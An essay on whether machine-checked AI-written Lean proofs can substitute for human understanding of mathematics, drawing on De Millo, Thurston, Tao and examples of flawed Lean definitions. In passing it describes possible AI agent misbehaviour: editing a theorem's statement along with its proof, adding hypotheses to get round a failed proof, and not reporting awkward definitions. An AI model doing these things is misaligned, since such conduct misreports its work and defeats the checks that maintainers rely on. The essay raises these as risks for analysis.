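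Formal checking also doesn't show that nobody needs to understand the library as a whole. In the same debate, Joseph Myers compared building a library to programming as Peter Naur described it, in which programmers build a shared mental model of why a program is designed as it is. Mathlib's contributors learn why some ways of expressing a concept work better than others, and which recurring patterns call for a new definition. Myers warned that an AI system might write 1,000 proofs using awkward definitions, and even tidy each proof, without ever reporting that the definitions were inconvenient.

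Someone citing one theorem doesn't need this knowledge, but somebody has to have it when the library needs a new design. Tau Ceti, the largest integrated library written by AI systems, gets much of it from people. Its documentation quotes the mathematician William Thurston on clarity and understanding as the product of mathematics, then leaves both to libraries that people curate. Tau Ceti also follows Mathlib's design decisions, so it doesn't test whether a library can do without human understanding altogether.

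### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the best-known case against relying on checkers. It opposes the formal verification of computer programs, arguing from how mathematicians come to believe theorems. It describes a proof as a message that its author explains to colleagues, writes up if they find it believable, and sends to referees. Readers then restate the result in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other subjects. After enough of this, mathematicians regard the theorem as established.

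De Millo and his co-authors thought a formal verification could never go through this process because it is so long and shallow that nobody would read it, and people could only believe it blindly. They also predicted that a verifier would never accept a real program, since every large program contains mistakes.

The prediction was wrong, and in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) point to verified compilers and parts of operating systems as evidence against it. They accept that proof is a social activity but see no conflict with formal checking. Leslie Lamport, whose *Letter to the Editor* (1979) appeared as a rebuttal to the original paper, later wrote that the paper had made excellent observations and drawn some wrong conclusions from them.

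One of the paper's own examples is a good argument for formal checking. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object, a homotopy group. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The impasse lasted until a third group obtained a new proof that supported the Americans. If both original groups had been able to formalize their proofs, a sound kernel could have accepted at most one.

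Much of the social process also works without anyone reading the proof. Many authors use a Mathlib theorem, generalise it or connect it with another subject after reading only its statement.

Another of the 1979 objections applies to AI agents. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that checking a program against its specification is useful only if the two were developed independently. If programmers change the specification whenever the program fails, a match between them means little. The same problem arises when an agent can edit both a theorem's statement and its proof, unless someone else wrote or checked Comparator's reference file.

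DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a response to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. They write that "correctness is not comprehension", and that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They argue that even if the statement and the checker were perfect, a proof would be practically useless if a graduate student could not learn a technique from it.

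This goes too far, because a single bit can be very useful. Knowing that the answer to Grothendieck's question about group schemes is no, for example, saves people from trying to prove that it is yes. In the discussion that Buzzard started in February 2026, Marcin Pilipczuk hoped that computer science conferences would one day require Lean proofs, since reviewers have no time to verify a hastily written 50-page appendix. DeMillo and Lipton are right that a checked proof doesn't do everything a good explanation does, but it is still useful.

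### Understanding as the product

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems. He compared the usual view to printing out the first 10,000 primes, as beginners with computers sometimes do before realising they didn't want the list. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove the four colour theorem. Thurston thought they wanted a proof they could understand, and that few of them doubted the result.

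Thurston's essay shows how formal text can lose some of this understanding. It lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including as a ratio of tiny changes, the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the best linear approximation to a function. Thurston says the differences between them begin to disappear when people translate them into formal definitions. A Lean file needs only one definition, and a reader who knows only that one may struggle to see when the derivative would be useful.

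Thurston also described his early work on the theory of foliations, which studies ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several major theorems, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, although many interesting questions remained. He blamed this partly on his papers, which were hard to learn from, and partly on a system that gives credit for theorems and so left little for others to gain. This is one person's recollection about papers that a human wrote, but it shows that correct proofs can hold back a subject if they arrive quickly and explain little. AI systems can now produce such proofs in many fields at once.

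*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending himself. He was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but said it steered the discussion away from reliability and the need for proof in the written record. A Lean proof addresses their concern better than most journal articles do, but it does not address Thurston's concern with human understanding.

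Lean users debated both concerns together in November 2025. The debate began with a slide by the mathematician Emily Riehl, who proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated text as a proof unless someone had formally verified it. Terence Tao added that people who work out a proof also compare strategies and learn from failed attempts. Some of what they learn reaches the reader, for example through the order of the steps or a change of notation. Tao wrote that a machine-generated proof may be completely correct "yet lack the penumbra of additional insight and understanding".

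Riehl agreed that this justified a higher standard for AI. She argued that human proofs have more evidence behind them than appears on the page, because an author can often fill a gap when asked and a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake.

Vergo replied that AI systems can keep better records than people do. Chalkboards get erased, but an agent's failed attempts, error messages and changes of strategy can be stored. Tao had found such records useful when working with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions, because its intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than its final results. Timothy Chow, another participant, objected that a full record of every wrong turn can make a proof harder to follow. Somebody still has to find the insight in the record, and for a 13-million-line proof that could take longer than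 reading the proof itself.

### Repairing and generalising proofs

Understanding also has practical uses, such as repairing and generalising proofs, which the kernel can't do. People often reply that AI could take over each of these uses. If it did, the AI system's skill, rather than formal checking, would have replaced a person's understanding, and we would need separate evidence of that skill.

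There is good evidence that formal checking can replace understanding when proofs need repair. AI agents restored nearly all the projects that broke in Lean Pool's last upgrade, and nobody had to understand the proofs first. An agent doesn't need the old argument, since it can look for a new proof of the same statement. Understanding still helps human readers make repairs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) explains that a misplaced sign is less likely to be fatal if a proof has a clear strategy that resembles earlier successful arguments, because a reader can correct it in the spirit of the original.

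The difficulty comes when a theorem's statement has to change. Suppose a library contains the theorem that a graph with n points has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, and its maintainers widen the definition of a graph to allow an edge from a point to itself. The theorem becomes false, because a single point can now have one edge and the formula gives 0. An agent could add the hypothesis that the graph has no such edges, or raise the bound to n(n + 1)/2. Both versions are easy to prove, and the choice depends on what later theorems need. Whoever approves the change has to understand the statement and how it is used, but very little of the proof.

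Finding the right generality depends more on the proof itself. The first section's proof of `even_add_even` ends with `omega`, which works for integers and natural numbers but not for more general objects. If a tool replaced the natural numbers with a general type and reran the proof, the proof would fail, although the theorem still holds whenever addition is associative and commutative. A person who follows the argument can see this because it only rearranges (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b).

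Current AI systems could easily generalise this example, but they seem to underuse such structure when they write proofs. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared formal proofs with their cut-free forms, which repeat a lemma's proof wherever the lemma is used. If a proof uses a 50-step lemma ten times, the cut-free form needs 500 steps for it, while the original needs 50 steps and ten short references. Aryal found that AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the available compression, compared with 73 per cent in Mathlib.

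For proofs that call no automation, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent, so differences in how proofs use automation may explain part of the gap but not all of it. The measure shows how well proofs exploit repeated reasoning, which is related to generality but not the same.

The history of Euler's formula shows how hard it can be to choose a level of generality. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians reformulated the theorem for almost two hundred years. DeMillo and Lipton use this example to argue that formal definitions can't be taken for granted.

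A kernel would have helped at the start by rejecting any proof that covered the picture frame. But it would have accepted both a version restricted to cubes and one for all convex solids. To choose between such versions, mathematicians had to work out which features of a solid the argument relied on.

### Noticing a bad definition

People who work through a proof may notice that it is suspiciously easy. Human reviewers also find statements that are too weak. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a formalization in kinetic theory, the study of gases as large collections of moving particles, in which a reviewer caught a statement that held only trivially.

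AI systems can do much of this work by testing the statement instead of reading the proof. An agent could try to:

- derive a contradiction from the hypotheses;
- construct an example that satisfies all of them;
- prove the theorem with one hypothesis removed;
- prove that every object satisfies a new definition.

The first of these tests would expose `even_of_bounds`, whose hypotheses require a number to be below 3 and above 5. The last would expose `IsEven`, because the agent would prove that every natural number satisfies it. An agent may fail to find a contradiction that exists, but an example that meets all the hypotheses proves there is none.

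These tests can replace much of what people learn from reading a proof, but someone who understands what the definition is for has to interpret the results. For example, a result showing that every number is even would be alarming, while one showing that every number is at least 0 would be harmless.

### Judging importance and reusing methods

A theorem's importance depends mostly on its statement and its connections to other results. Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separates significance from a proof's validity and a statement's faithfulness, and argues that the number of qualified readers limits how much anyone can assess. AI reviewers have judged significance for Lean Pool, but nobody has measured how good their judgements are.

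Sometimes the proof is more important than the theorem. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg became famous for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem about half a century after others had proved it. Because of proof irrelevance, adding the second proof to a formal library would provide nothing new for proving other theorems. The proof's value would lie in what people, or AI systems, learned from reading it.

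The need to understand a proof is clearest when someone applies its method to another problem. De Millo and colleagues give the example of forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen introduced in set theory in the 1960s. At first hardly anyone understood Cohen's proof. Other mathematicians then reinterpreted forcing in algebraic terms, connected it with familiar ideas in logic and generalised it, until graduate students were learning it routinely. They could not have done this with only the statement of Cohen's theorem.

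OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows that a fluid under a smooth external force can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that one can have every reason to trust the formal proof and still lack a clear explanation of how the singularity forms. Someone who wants to know whether a similar breakdown happens without the external force needs that explanation.

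AI may be able to provide that understanding. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematicians Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers think that only the order has changed, and that people will understand the Navier–Stokes proof some weeks after its discovery instead of before. The essay also quotes M. Levent Doğan, who asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it makes no such prediction, and argues only that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before they accept the result.

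The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) suggests that people could reach such an understanding by isolating manageable pieces of a long machine proof and rederiving them by familiar methods, perhaps with the help of AI. This might also lead to a simpler proof.

An AI system could also reuse a method without explaining it to anyone. So far, the evidence from formal libraries is mostly about reusing results. For example, Lean Pool's proof of the Kurosh subgroup theorem builds on theorems about graphs already in the archive, and Ilin cites an audit in which Lean Pool was the most reused of the outside repositories. Reusing a result requires only its statement. But AI systems can also read one another's proofs, and there is no obvious reason they could not learn techniques that way.

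If they can, new theorems may keep coming even when no person understands the old ones. Some mathematicians would still say that understanding matters for other reasons. In the February discussion, Patrick Massot supposed for the sake of argument that AI could one day write a better Mathlib than people can. He called this a dystopia, because people study pure mathematics for the pleasure of slowly understanding it and sharing what they understand. Mirek Olšák replied that people still enjoy chess although computers have long played it better. Snir Broshi doubted the comparison, since a chess player can choose a human opponent, but a mathematician can't make a solved problem unsolved.

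Massot's argument doesn't depend on any limit to AI's abilities. If a person wants understanding from mathematics, a checked proof can help them get it but can't replace it. An engineer who only needs an error bound has no such reason to read the proof.

### Reading only the statement

Most users are closer to the engineer than to Massot, at least most of the time. Mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Asperti and colleagues note that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages in some 500 articles by about a hundred authors. After three years, the reviewers of Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then began a project to verify it formally.

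People can have far less to read if they audit only the statements. In a set of AI-generated results from August 2026, Kallel found 20.6 megabytes of checked proofs and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements to audit, a ratio of 379 to 1. However, the statements introduced 218 new definitions instead of relying on a library that people had already vetted. They were about as long as a substantial article, but much harder to read.

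These precedents support the argument less than they seem to. Perhaps nobody has read the whole classification of finite simple groups, but its contributors understood their parts and could answer questions about them. Appel and Haken knew why their computer had to examine each configuration in the four colour theorem, even though nobody wanted to check them all by hand. In both cases understanding was incomplete or divided among many people, but with an AI-written proof there may be nobody who understands any part of it.

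In a 1979 reply to De Millo and colleagues, the computer scientist W. D. Maurer compared program verifiers to compilers. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, he argued, because people trust the compiler, and they could come to trust verifiers in the same way. This is a good reason not to read the low-level proof that Lean sends to its kernel, but a weaker reason not to read the Lean source, which corresponds to the program that people write and maintain.

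As AI agents take over maintenance, they may be able to write a new proof whenever the old one breaks. The Lean proof would then be more like machine code, with the statement and an informal plan as the source code that people have to keep readable.

Some users need the proof even when they know the theorem is true. In the February discussion, Gregory Wickham pointed out that a formal proof of a paper's theorem doesn't show that the paper's own proof is correct. A referee checking the published argument would need a formal version of that argument. Daniel Morrison imagined an AI system producing an incomprehensible proof that a paper is wrong, and doubted that the paper's author would believe it. An author who did believe it would still want to know which step had failed.

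### Does later use make a definition trustworthy?

Tau Ceti's maintainers expect most of the trust in AI-written definitions to come from later use. In De Millo and colleagues' account, theorems also gain credibility when people use them and no contradiction follows.

A wrong definition in a library never leads to a contradiction, because it is a valid definition of something else. Later work can expose it only when a theorem that should be true turns out to have no proof. A false theorem, by contrast, would eventually let someone prove anything, which is why DeMillo and Lipton worry about a single undetected error.

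Here is a definition of a prime number with a small slip:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 < p ∧ ∀ m, m ∣ p → m = 1 ∨ m = p

theorem eight_dvd (p : ℕ) (hp : IsPrime p) : 8 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1

theorem exists_prime_factor (n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

The author wrote `2 < p` instead of `2 ≤ p`, so the definition covers every prime except 2. The theorem `eight_dvd` is provable because the square of any odd number is one more than a multiple of 8. With the correct definition it would be false, since 2² − 1 = 3. An AI system could prove hundreds of theorems like this one, and they would make the definition look well tested.

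The theorem `exists_prime_factor` has no proof, because 2, 4 and 8 have no odd prime factor. Anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck and may find the slip. The two theorems differ in how they use the definition. In `eight_dvd` it is a hypothesis, and in `exists_prime_factor` it is part of the conclusion. For a definition that lets in too much, such as `IsEven`, the pattern is reversed:

| Mistake in the definition | Theorems that assume it | Theorems that conclude it |
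|---|---|---|
| covers too little (`IsPrime`) | easier to prove | harder to prove, perhaps false |
| covers too much (`IsEven`) | harder to prove, perhaps false | easier to prove |

For instance, the square of an even number is always a multiple of 4. This is false under the faulty `IsEven`, which counts 7 as even, because 7² = 49 is not a multiple of 4. An attempt to prove it would therefore reveal the problem.

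An agent may still respond to a failed proof by adding a hypothesis, such as requiring in `exists_prime_factor` that n is not a power of 2. People who know that every number above 1 has a prime factor would see at once that something was wrong. In a new theory, where nobody has such expectations, the extra condition might look natural.

Later use is also a weak test of a definition if the later theorems come from the same source. An AI model that misunderstands a concept may choose theorems that fit its misunderstanding, so even many such theorems are weaker evidence than one proof that the definition agrees with an independent one. An attempt to prove that `IsPrime` agrees with Mathlib's definition of a prime would fail at 2.

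Some poor definitions are correct but awkward to use, and these may never cause a proof to fail. Buzzard's group rejected its early versions of schemes and group cohomology after student projects exposed their problems. An AI system that can easily write long proofs can work around such definitions indefinitely.

Tau Ceti's scale could therefore help in some cases but do little in others. In a library of 6.5 million lines, a bad definition has many chances to cause trouble, especially if the roadmaps include theorems that use it both as a hypothesis and as a conclusion, and comparisons with other people's definitions. The number of theorems that depend on a definition is much weaker evidence of whether it is right.
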